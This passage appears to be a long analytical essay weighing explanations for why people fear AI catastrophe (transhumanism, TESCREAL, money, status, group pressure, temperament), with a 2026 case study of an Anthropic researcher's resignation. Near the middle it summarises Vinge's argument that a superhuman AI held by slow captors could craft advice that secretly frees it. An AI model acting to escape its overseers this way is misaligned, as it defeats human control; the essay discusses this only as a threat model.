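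Suppose 95% of the 1,000 members in a survey are atheists and only 50 people are religious. Suppose also that 30% of the atheists worry a great deal, compared with 20% of the religious members. That is a sizeable difference, and the substitute-faith account predicts it. But the margin of error for a group of 50 is about 11 points, so the survey could easily miss a real difference or find one that doesn't exist. Researchers would do better to recruit extra religious members, or to compare atheists who grew up in a religion with atheists who didn't. The second comparison would also test whether losing a faith is what matters.

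Atheism might still help explain who joins LessWrong, but a website about reasoning and science would probably attract mostly non-religious readers even if it never discussed AI. A better comparison group would be another community of young, technically minded atheists, such as open-source programmers. If they worry much less about AI catastrophe, lack of religion can't be what sets LessWrong readers apart.

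People in the technology world who dismiss the danger can serve as a rough comparison group. Torres counts them as members of the same "secular religion" as the people who fear AI, and Epstein compares the quarrel between them to skirmishes among sects. That may describe the hostility well, but if the same faith produces both people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up, it can't explain why someone wants to stop it.

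Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who rejects Torres's grouping, has a simpler explanation for the split, which is that the two sides disagree about what AI will be able to do. According to Brennan, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many people who worry about AI think it could kill everyone or take apart the asteroid belt for building material. People with such different expectations would disagree about the danger whatever their religious needs. There is sharp disagreement within Brennan's own circle too. Brennan has friends at Anthropic and knows others who think the company is part of the problem, and describes parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct".

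Torres lost one religion, found another in transhumanism, then left that too, and now claims to be an "ardent apostate" from the whole movement. But Torres still fears AI, and told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to build artificial general intelligence is one in which humans are "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". This suggests that the fear did not depend on the substitute faith.

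## Tracing the belief to transhumanism

Torres, who has left transhumanism but still fears AI, thinks transhumanism explains a good deal about why other people build and fear AI. A critic who traces the belief in AI catastrophe to transhumanists could mean that the idea began among transhumanists, that people who hold it today tend to be transhumanists, or that they hold it because they want a superhuman future.

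Critics often show where the belief came from and conclude something about what its holders want, which doesn't follow. Babylonian priests recorded eclipses to read omens. Modern astronomers use the same records to work out how the Earth's rotation has slowed, and don't care about the omens.

### Warnings before the movement existed

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but an organised movement appeared only in the late 1980s. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988. Its members, the Extropians, thought that intelligence and lifespans could grow without limit, and trusted free markets more than governments to bring this about. These dates come from Globaia, which has published a digest of Torres's work on the subject.

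By 1988 people had been writing about dangerous thinking machines for more than twenty years, so the worry is older than the organised movement. Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* cites Good's speculation of 1965 and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, a novel serialised in the 1960s in which the law forbids thinking machines. It also cites a 1966 book by Hannes Alfvén that later appeared in English as *The End of Man?*

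Vinge also argued that attempts to control a superhuman machine would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the captors would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, which is enough time to devise helpful advice that would also set the prisoner free. Engineers could instead build rules into the machine, but Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the more dangerous version. Readers can assess both arguments without wanting to become superhuman themselves.

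Vinge did have such wishes. He thought immortality might be achievable, and when he imagined a universe full of benevolent gods, he added that he might like to become one. But even his best case troubled him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it had once been. In the same essay he said that human extinction was possible and might not be the scariest possibility.

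Two of the people who later did most to develop the case for AI catastrophe, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, were active Extropians in the 1990s. The Extropians' mailing list gave people like them somewhere to discuss superintelligence when most AI researchers didn't take it seriously. Bostrom also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. According to Torres in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined it in transhumanist terms, and he broadened the definition a year later. Under a transhumanist definition, a future where people live comfortably for a million years but never become posthuman might count as a catastrophe, though most people would mind it far less than extinction.

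Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children, alongside nuclear war and a takeover by superintelligence. This item is odd enough that a later author who also listed it would probably have got it from Bostrom or his circle. But the question AI Impacts puts to researchers covers only extinction and permanent disempowerment, which people can fear without being transhumanists. So the claim that the belief came from transhumanism is wrong about the basic worry but roughly right about the detailed modern argument, much of which transhumanists worked out.

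### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because he assumed that a mind far cleverer than ours would work out what was right and do it. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to help bring it about. He later came to expect that superintelligence would, by default, exterminate humanity.

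He described the change in a series of essays in September 2008, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). By his own account, he changed slowly and reluctantly. In 2001 he was already writing about "Friendly AI", a superintelligence designed to be good for people, but he treated it as a contingency plan in case his original idea failed. He still thought his 1997 strategy was basically sound, and he says that until then he had been finding justifications for not working on AI morality.

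According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky saw his mistakes when he thought of an optimisation process. He had assumed that intelligence brings wisdom with it, but he began to see it as a physical process that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Such a process can have any goal. Suppose engineers build a superintelligence that does as much good as possible, then copy it and add one step that reverses the copy's goal. The copy is just as intelligent but does as much harm as possible. If both machines are possible, intelligence alone doesn't make a machine good, and somebody has to get its goals right.

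Yudkowsky later asked visitors to his homepage to treat anything he had written in or before 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name. He then spent years trying to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Yudkowsky now thinks research should stop indefinitely, because nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that won't wipe out humanity.

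Torres stresses how little Yudkowsky's hopes have changed. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres quotes him as saying that he isn't worried about "being replaced by a better organism" but is worried that the replacement won't be better. Yudkowsky has also said he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, though he added that people don't face this choice now. On this reading, he has always wanted a superhuman future and fears the machines now being built because he thinks they will ruin it.

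The same history can also be read as a belief changing despite the believer's desires. Yudkowsky had built a career and a plan on superintelligence being good for us, which gave him a strong motive to keep believing it. If his account is accurate, that motive delayed his change of mind by several years. A desire that stayed the same also can't explain by itself why he was hopeful in 1997 and frightened later. Something else must have changed, probably his view of whether intelligence brings goodness with it.

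I think both readings are partly right, though the second does more to explain the fear. The desire explains why the question mattered so much to him, and the argument about goals explains why his answer changed. The main weakness of this evidence is that Yudkowsky wrote his account years afterwards, and people tend to tidy up stories about how they realized they were wrong. A historian could check it against what he posted at the time.

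### Gebru and Torres's argument

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a broader case about transhumanism in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They argue that seven ideologies form a single bundle, which they call TESCREAL after the initials. The acronym began as a way to save space. Torres told the Truthdig audience that whenever they mentioned someone like Bostrom, they had to explain his links to one movement after another. Globaia gives these dates and people:

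| Ideology | When it took shape | Central idea | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Word 1957, movement late 1980s | People should use technology to transcend their biology | Huxley, Bostrom, More |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order can expand without limit | More, Morrow |
| Singularitarianism | Word 1991, Kurzweil's bestseller 2005 | Self-improving AI will soon transform everything | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
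| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | Posthumans will spread through space and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should do the most good they can, using evidence | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | The far future matters enormously | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord |

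Gebru and Torres support the idea of common origins by tracing transhumanism back to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Huxley developed transhumanism around the time he was president of the British Eugenics Society, from 1959 to 1962. Genetic engineering later made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the resulting movement a second wave of eugenics, with transhumanism at its centre.

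*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the rest of Gebru and Torres's evidence. The same people appear in several of the movements, and billionaires who share some of the ideas have put tens of billions of dollars into them. The movements also share a story in which AI brings either utopia or doom, and a preoccupation with IQ. As an example of this preoccupation, Gebru and Torres cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist. She described a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested, in which a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points.

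Gebru and Torres conclude that the push to build artificial general intelligence continues the eugenic tradition. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, states that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that companies should build systems with defined purposes, because nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything. Whether that argument is sound does not depend on Huxley's links to eugenics.

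*Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts their account and adds that the "humanity" these movements hope to liberate leaves out Black people and other marginalised groups. It also claims that the threat of apocalypse drives members to build superintelligence first instead of deterring them from building it. This could explain why someone who fears AI would join an AI company, but it doesn't explain where the fear comes from.

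The paper is mainly about why people build general AI, and only secondarily about why they fear it. Torres says the bundle contains two schools, accelerationists and "doomers", who imagine much the same utopia and differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to kill everyone. A shared utopia can't explain that difference, and neither could a shared secular religion.

Longtermism doesn't by itself explain the belief that AI catastrophe is likely, because it concerns how bad a catastrophe would be. Bostrom has estimated that 10<sup>58</sup> digital people could live in the accessible universe. On that figure, even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them amounts to an expected loss of 10<sup>49</sup> lives, compared with about eight billion people alive now. A longtermist who accepts this calculation has a reason to work on AI risk at almost any probability, and so doesn't need to believe that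 the probability is high. Gebru remembers hearing roughly this argument from someone who had been to an effective altruism conference more than ten years earlier. In Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, Ethan Zuckerman likewise attributes MacAskill's concern to the value of future people, which would make even a small chance of destruction matter.

Brennan replies that the people who worry most don't rely on tiny probabilities, because they think superintelligence is likely and close. If so, their worry depends little on longtermism either. A 10% chance of everyone dying is an expected loss of 800 million people now alive, which is alarming even without a theory about the far future.

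### Becker on doom and salvation

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, goes further than Torres in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that predictions of doom and of salvation rest on the same fantasy, that a clever enough machine could do almost anything. Optimists imagine such a machine abolishing death and filling the galaxy with people, while pessimists imagine it destroying us.

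The two sides share a premise, just as two engineers who disagree about whether a dam will hold both think there is a lot of water behind it. Showing that the premise is a fantasy requires evidence about computers, physics and economics. Becker offers arguments of that kind, such as those about the limits to exponential growth, and they deserve an answer whatever anyone's motives are.

Salvation also requires more capable technology than doom does. To make people live for ever, a machine would have to understand ageing in every organ and keep repairing the damage. To cause a catastrophe, it might need to be very good at only a few things, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer networks. Someone could therefore accept most of what Becker says about immortality and space colonies and still worry about extinction. Becker's argument is strongest against people who expect a machine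 with practically unlimited powers, as some writers on AI catastrophe do.

### The quarrel over the acronym

James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, have called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory. They object that it groups philosophies with incompatible principles, and they were still arguing against it in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). Both want a left-wing futurism, so they have reason to resent being grouped with libertarian Extropians.

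Their point about disagreement is sound, but Gebru and Torres can accept it and still claim that the movements descend from the same source. The objection is stronger against a critic who uses the acronym to infer what a particular person wants. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. But Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, as Torres (2023) reports in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*.

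Brennan, writing in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, concedes that the term describes something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both think that human minds aren't unique, that AI will matter enormously and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares an outsider in Silicon Valley to a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats, who would notice how much they agreed on, such as the right to vote. But Brennan doesn't think that shared premises amount to a shared creed. Plenty of effective altruists accept the arguments about AI risk and reject transhumanism.

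The philosopher Seth Lazar complained that the account is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on the reader. Lazar's second objection matters for the claim about the belief's origins, because anyone who studies only people with transhumanist connections will find those connections everywhere.

In *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the movement's forum, another effective altruist applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their language about millenarianism to Christian and left-wing debates of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that history is accurate, few readers will think it settles whether Gebru and Torres are correct. Tracing fears about AI to the Extropians likewise doesn't settle whether those fears are justified.

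### Whether worried people are transhumanists

Gebru and Torres show overlap among leaders, especially a few very well-connected ones. They designed the acronym TESCREAL to describe people like Bostrom who belonged to many movements at once, so it naturally fits them. We can't infer from it how common transhumanism is among ordinary LessWrong readers, let alone among everyone who fears AI.

LessWrong's surveys of its readers have asked about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and about threats to humanity. Researchers could use individual answers, but not community-wide totals, to check whether the readers who want to be frozen are also the ones who fear AI.

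Cryonics is an imperfect measure, though. A person who expects AI to kill everyone in ten years has little reason to pay for a century in a freezer, so the fear could reduce sign-ups among people who would love to live for ever. A better survey would ask people directly whether they would like to live for 500 years, copy their minds into computers or see posthumans replace us. The answers may well differ. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a call to halt work on superintelligence, lists what the builders of superintelligence hope for. It treats cures for disease and the reversal of ageing as mostly good, but doesn't put human upgrades and mind uploading in that group. Whether it counts as transhumanist therefore depends on which of these a survey asks about.

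Some of the best-known people who warn about AI don't fit the overlap claim. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became known for their research on neural networks, and Stuart Russell co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. None of them came to prominence through transhumanism, and Hinton and Bengio became alarmed late in their careers, after watching AI systems improve. They may have learned the arguments from transhumanists, particularly Russell, who has advised the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations on Globaia's list. But learning an argument from a transhumanist doesn't make someone a transhumanist, so this would show where their arguments came from, not that the two groups overlap.

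Members of the public are a larger exception, since probably few of the Americans who told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity are transhumanists. Torres is another exception. In Truthdig, Torres condemns the whole transhumanist project but urges people to stop the builders of superintelligence as urgently as they would stop a killer asteroid. So the overlap between transhumanism and the expectation of AI catastrophe is probably strong among the founders of the rationalist community, unknown among its present members and weak elsewhere.

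### Whether wanting a superhuman future produces the fear

If the desire causes the fear, people who want a superhuman future should be more afraid of AI than people who know as much about it but don't want that future. Those who want it most should be the most afraid. The well-known cases don't fit this prediction. Kurzweil wants to merge with machines and expects it to go well. The Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life a desirable next step in evolution and said the outcome is "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed up in 2018 to have his brain preserved for later uploading.

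Some people go further and welcome the end of human rule. The computer scientist Richard Sutton says that AI succession is inevitable and could displace us from existence, and that we should embrace it. If asked for the probability that AI will permanently disempower humanity, Sutton might well give a higher number than Hinton, and wishful thinking could explain that. But Sutton isn't warning of a catastrophe, so his case doesn't help explain why other people are.

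A few famous examples can't settle the matter, because a critic can point to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who had the transhumanist desire and came to fear AI. Together, the cases suggest that the desire is compatible with almost any estimate of the danger. It can't be enough to produce the fear, and it isn't necessary either, since Torres has the fear without the desire. It could still make the fear more likely.

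The desire to become posthuman better explains who took superintelligence seriously first. In the 1990s most researchers thought superintelligence was remote or silly, and Gebru recalls that many people in the field were still laughing at Elon Musk's warnings about AI years later. Someone who longed to become posthuman had a reason to think about it anyway, and once they decided such a machine was possible, they would eventually have to ask what it would do. Enthusiasts for a technology often notice its dangers early because they think about it more than others do.

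This weaker claim can be tested. If transhumanist desire mainly affected who considered AI risk early, transhumanists should be common among people who began to worry before about 2012 and much rarer among those who began after chatbots became popular. If the desire still leads people to fear AI, transhumanists should be common among the newcomers too. A survey could test both possibilities by asking people when they first became worried, what kind of future they would like, how much they know about AI and how likely they think AI catastrophe is, using the same definition of catastrophe and the same time span for everyone. A comparison of transhumanists with others who know a similar amount about AI would need about 300 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 20% and 30%.

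Even a clear difference wouldn't show whether the desire or the belief came first, because people who already believe in superintelligence may start to want what it could offer. To help settle this, a researcher could use the Extropians' old messages to record what each regular contributor hoped for in the 1990s, without knowing what they believed later, and then find out how likely they now think a catastrophe is. If the most eager contributors became the most frightened, the desire account would have its first good evidence. If the eager and lukewarm contributors split between Kurzweil's view and Yudkowsky's in about the same proportions, desire would explain why the eager ones were on the list but not which view they adopted.

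## Weighing money, status, temperament and group pressure

Critics attribute warnings about AI to ordinary motives more often than to a longing to become posthuman. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween open letter in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng asked why people who understand AI warn of human extinction, a danger he considers science fiction. Several of his answers concern money. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including developers who release their models openly. Some entrepreneurs use the danger to attract investors, because a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot!" Others might campaign for safety laws and then sell companies help complying with them.

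Ng also mentions social rewards, saying that spreading fear is an easy way to get noticed and lets a developer or legislator "play savior". He says he has seen people make mild statements, receive praise, and then "double down and become more alarmist over time", partly because they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before.

Ng adds that the motives of any specific person are "hard to guess", so he usually argues about policies on their merits. He also discloses his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source software. The motives he lists are hypotheses, since he doesn't compare people who warn about AI with similar people who don't. Other critics also cite pressure from colleagues and an anxious temperament as explanations.

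| Motive | How it would work | What should be true if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Warnings advertise a product's power, or bring in rules that suit big companies | People with more to gain warn more, and warn more loudly in public than in private |
| Status | Alarm earns attention and a heroic role | Alarm spreads where people admire it and fades where they mock it |
| Commitment | People stick to what they have said publicly | Those who have spoken out respond less to new evidence than those who kept quiet |
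| Group pressure | Members adopt the views of colleagues and funders | People grow more worried after joining and less worried after leaving |
| Temperament | Anxious people expect the worst | People who were already anxious expect AI catastrophe more, along with other disasters |

Money and status can give people a reason to say something. They explain a belief only if people also convince themselves of what they benefit from saying. That happens, but showing that someone profits from a warning doesn't show that they came to believe it for that reason.

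### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, is a useful case because critics have accused him of nearly everything in the table. A 27-year-old British mathematician, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a thread on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies are under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they think a competitor would go faster if they stopped.

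He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, but he doesn't think today's models could kill everyone. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that the worst they can do is perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that the AI industry imposed this story on everyone else. He says technology companies exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and a public poorly equipped to challenge technologists. He thinks they promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim preposterous and pictures him "huffing the fumes" of his workplace.

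Ball's account has the order of events partly backwards. He cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed. Richard Seymour, another critic of the warnings, notes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI, so at OpenAI the belief helped to create the business. Ball is more convincing about whose opinions get attention. A junior researcher's opinion was reported around the world largely because of where he worked, and few reporters asked where he had got it.

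### Whether the warnings pay

Seymour uses the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. A machine that could end the human race sounds like one worth a large share of the world's investment. Hamiel thinks rivalry makes this worse, because if the head of OpenAI says his product could kill everyone and the head of Anthropic doesn't, OpenAI seems to have the better product.

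Coxon anticipated the charge that he had a financial motive. He said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he left after four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested, or became theirs to keep (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*).

These details come from Coxon himself, and critics dispute one of them. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) says that by most accounts he was there for less than two months, and quotes a commentator who relies on a photograph of him at a conference on 8 July. If that is right, he was further from vesting than he said, and was careless or dishonest about the dates. But he would still have left with no Anthropic shares, because in both versions he left before six months.

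By the dates he gave, the shares would have begun to vest in early November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's flotation valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. Nobody has published how many shares he would have received, so how much he gave up is unknown.

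Leaving early is good evidence against one motive, a wish to push up the price of his own Anthropic shares. It doesn't touch several others:

- He kept shares in OpenAI, which would gain if talk of danger raises the value of every leading AI company.
- He might find paid work in AI safety, where a famous resignation is a qualification.
- He could want attention, or the approval of people who share his fears.
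- An anxious person might give up the shares just as readily as a calm one.

At Stanford University on 9 November, a professor asked him why he didn't give up his OpenAI shares. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he agreed they were "blood money" and said he liked money. People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He also plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety research. If he keeps the promise, he will lose the financial motive to talk up OpenAI, though some of the money may go to the field that could employ him.

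The shares don't fit the sales-pitch theory well anyway. Coxon has suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, and he wants Anthropic to refuse to let AI systems build their successors. Investors pay over a trillion dollars for these companies because they expect growth, and a ban would remove much of it. His warnings would enrich him only if they added more to the value of his shares as advertising than his proposals would take away.

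Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon is even harder to explain as advertising. Hubinger, who still works for Anthropic, said the company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and is "not clearly on track" to have one. That doesn't fit Ng's description of a saviour who says that other people's AI is dangerous and "mine will be safe".

The theory that warnings protect big companies from competition has a sounder economic basis. Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. A compulsory audit costing $5 million would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. Some people who want faster AI development see Coxon's resignation as part of a plot to bring in such rules. Whether a rule favours big companies depends on its details. A rule that applies only to the largest models costs small companies little, whereas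 requiring a licence for every developer would help the incumbents. Coxon's ban falls between the two, because it would hurt the leading companies but also stop others from catching up.

If AI companies' warnings were a sales pitch, we would expect them to be stronger in public than in private. Coxon claims the opposite, that many executives and senior researchers at these companies tone down their words for the press and then "express fear privately". This is hearsay from someone with a case to make, but researchers could check it by asking a company's staff for anonymous estimates of the risk and comparing them with what its leaders say in public. They could also now check whether Anthropic's share price rises relative to other technology shares on days when prominent people issue warnings.

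Promises to give money away are weaker evidence against the money explanation than they first appear. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. They would keep about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. The historian Benjamin Soskis told reporters that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

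Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He thinks the fear also gives people a reason to keep building AI, because conscientious people conclude that someone worse will build it if they don't. On this view, money explains why a company tolerates employees who predict extinction, and perhaps why it hires them, but not how they came to expect it. Most believers own no shares in such companies, and answering an AI Impacts questionnaire doesn't raise a company's share price.

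### Attention and public promises

Coxon certainly got attention. Townhall says an account with almost no previous activity gained hundreds of thousands of followers within hours, the *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive feature ready, and three well-known advocates of AI regulation reposted the thread in its first 15 minutes. When the television interviewer Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon said "Not at all". But Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. The two accounts are compatible only if he thought Baier meant something more formal than advice.

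He planned the publicity, which shows that he wanted people to hear the warning. Both a sincere person and a vain one would want that, so we can't use the planning to distinguish between them.

The odds of becoming famous this way are more informative, and in September they looked poor. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023, and none of the others had such an effect. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, says that many people have left the industry for the same reasons without the public hearing of them. More than 1,100 employees of these companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support "deliberately pacing" AI development. A signature among 1,100 earns hardly any fame. (Colleagues can see who signed, though, so pressure from them might explain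 some of the signatures.)

Status probably explains when people speak better than it explains what they think. Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview about hostility to AI, suggests that famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have helped keep technical work on AI safety from seeming low-status. If so, a researcher who admits to the fear risks less status than before Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. The status account therefore fits recent converts better than the Extropians of the 1990s, whose interest in superintelligence most AI researchers found silly. However, people whose views are ridiculed in their profession can still gain status within a small group, such as a mailing list.

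Ng's theory about consistency applies only once someone has made a public statement. According to Alberto, Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before he resigned, so the theory can't explain how he acquired them. The wish to be consistent might have made him more extreme afterwards, but the evidence from the first two months is mixed. In September he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of the next year. In November he told the news agency AFP that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027, the same deadline. At Stanford he said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might even go back. This suggests he didn't feel bound to defend every earlier decision, though he expressed no such doubt about the danger.

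Commitment can also hold people to either side of the debate. Yudkowsky's early commitment to building superintelligence slowed his change of mind without preventing it. For Coxon, staying was the choice consistent with his years of building models. To measure the effect directly, researchers could ask half of a group to publish their p(doom) under their own names and the other half to write it down privately, then show everyone the same new evidence about AI safety. If Ng is right, those who published should change their estimates less.

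### Colleagues, funders and recruitment

Groups can influence their members by persuading them or by making disagreement unpleasant. Coxon's description of Anthropic suggests that people there at least talk alike. He says that "endgame" and "crunch time" were his colleagues' own phrases, and that the consensus was that the next year or two would be decisive for humanity. UnHerd has asked whether social contagion explains such predictions, and cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who speaks of a "mass psychosis".

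Hamiel's remark about fumes implies that Coxon caught the belief at work. His biography makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. He read *Superintelligence* at school, which the Hindustan Times profile says helped to crystallise his fear of AI, and he joined a circle of rationalists in London after university. He didn't go to OpenAI until 2023. By his account, many people at OpenAI haven't taken in how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well. So he spent most of his career at the less worried company before moving to Anthropic, which The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) says he chose for its reputation for safety.

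In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, whom Gebru and Torres name as the leading modern cosmist, uses this history to make a different accusation, that Coxon is a long-standing believer who went into the companies to change them from inside. He notes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London residential college for people interested in politics and technology, which has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon reportedly won a scholarship of about $20,000 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the largest funders of effective altruism. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, so he has a financial stake in the industry whose dangers he pays others to warn about. Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, has long advised talented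 young people to take jobs at AI companies and influence them from within.

Goertzel calls Coxon's belief heartfelt, and he is probably right that it came before the job. A planned infiltration is harder to believe. A former colleague at OpenAI remembered Coxon as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. When a friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, he stayed. He says he assumed that governments would slow things down if necessary. He seems to have had a background worry that became more pressing as the models improved faster than he expected.

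The scholarship didn't cause his worry either, if he had already picked it up from Bostrom at school at least five years earlier. Funders can shape a field by paying people who already agree with them, without changing anyone's opinion. A group that recruits this way can appear to convert its members. In a hypothetical university with 1,000 students, 100 worry about AI catastrophe. A fellowship in AI safety attracts half of the worried students and one in thirty of the others. Over the next year, one-tenth of the worried fellows leave, as do two-thirds of the unworried ones, who find the work pointless.

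| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Fellows at the start | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| Fellows a year later | 45 | 10 | 82% |

Nobody in this example changes their mind, yet the fellows are far more worried than other students and seem to grow more worried as the fellowship goes on. Even surveying them twice would mislead a pollster who didn't track each person, including those who left.

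Friendship creates a similar problem. Coxon competed for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three of the six members of his team later worked for AI companies. One of the others, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned and wrote that "we may not survive this". They may have influenced each other, but two talented mathematicians of the same age and profession might also reach the same conclusion separately.

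Researchers could test whether a fellowship attracts worried people or makes people worried by asking applicants for their p(doom) before selection, then comparing how views change among those narrowly accepted and those narrowly rejected. If the two groups began with the same views and only the fellows grew more worried, the fellowship changed them, though it might have done so with good arguments. Worry caused by group pressure should fade once people leave and no longer need their colleagues' approval, whereas worry caused by a convincing argument should last. Coxon's departure isn't much of a test, because he left the companies and was immediately surrounded by AI safety advocates.

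A sociologist who spent a year inside such a group could learn whether members voice doubts at dinner and whether doubters still get grants, which no questionnaire would reveal. The published accounts of Coxon's route come from journalists and opponents, and one career can't show how often young people already hold the belief when they join and how often they acquire it in the group.

### Anxious people

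The post *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* asserts a strong version of the temperament account. It links extreme fears about AI to paranoid personality disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalised anxiety, schizotypal personality disorder and mania, but offers no measurements of people with those fears. The comparison with paranoia is also inexact, because a paranoid person sees malice where there is none, and the usual argument for AI catastrophe doesn't depend on malice.

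One reader agreed that people pay too much attention to bad news but didn't accept the rest. This reader, who is "not an AI doomer by any stretch", described how AI might disrupt American politics until the United States stopped protecting sea trade. Supply chains would then fail and many people would suffer. The scenario is far short of extinction, but it shows that someone can think calmly about how AI could go badly wrong, so it is wrong to diagnose everyone who worries.

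Billet's team measured neuroticism and conspiratorial thinking, and the Chilean survey measured anxiety about AI, which is different from being an anxious person. Neither study recorded participants' p(doom), so neither shows whether neurotic or conspiratorially minded people give a higher one.

A study would need only about 200 people to reliably detect a correlation of 0.2 between temperament and estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. That correlation would be interesting but small, accounting for 4% of the variation in people's estimates. Researchers should also ask the same people about pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Someone who expects the worst in general should give high estimates for all of them, and temperament alone can't explain why a person fears AI much more than the rest.

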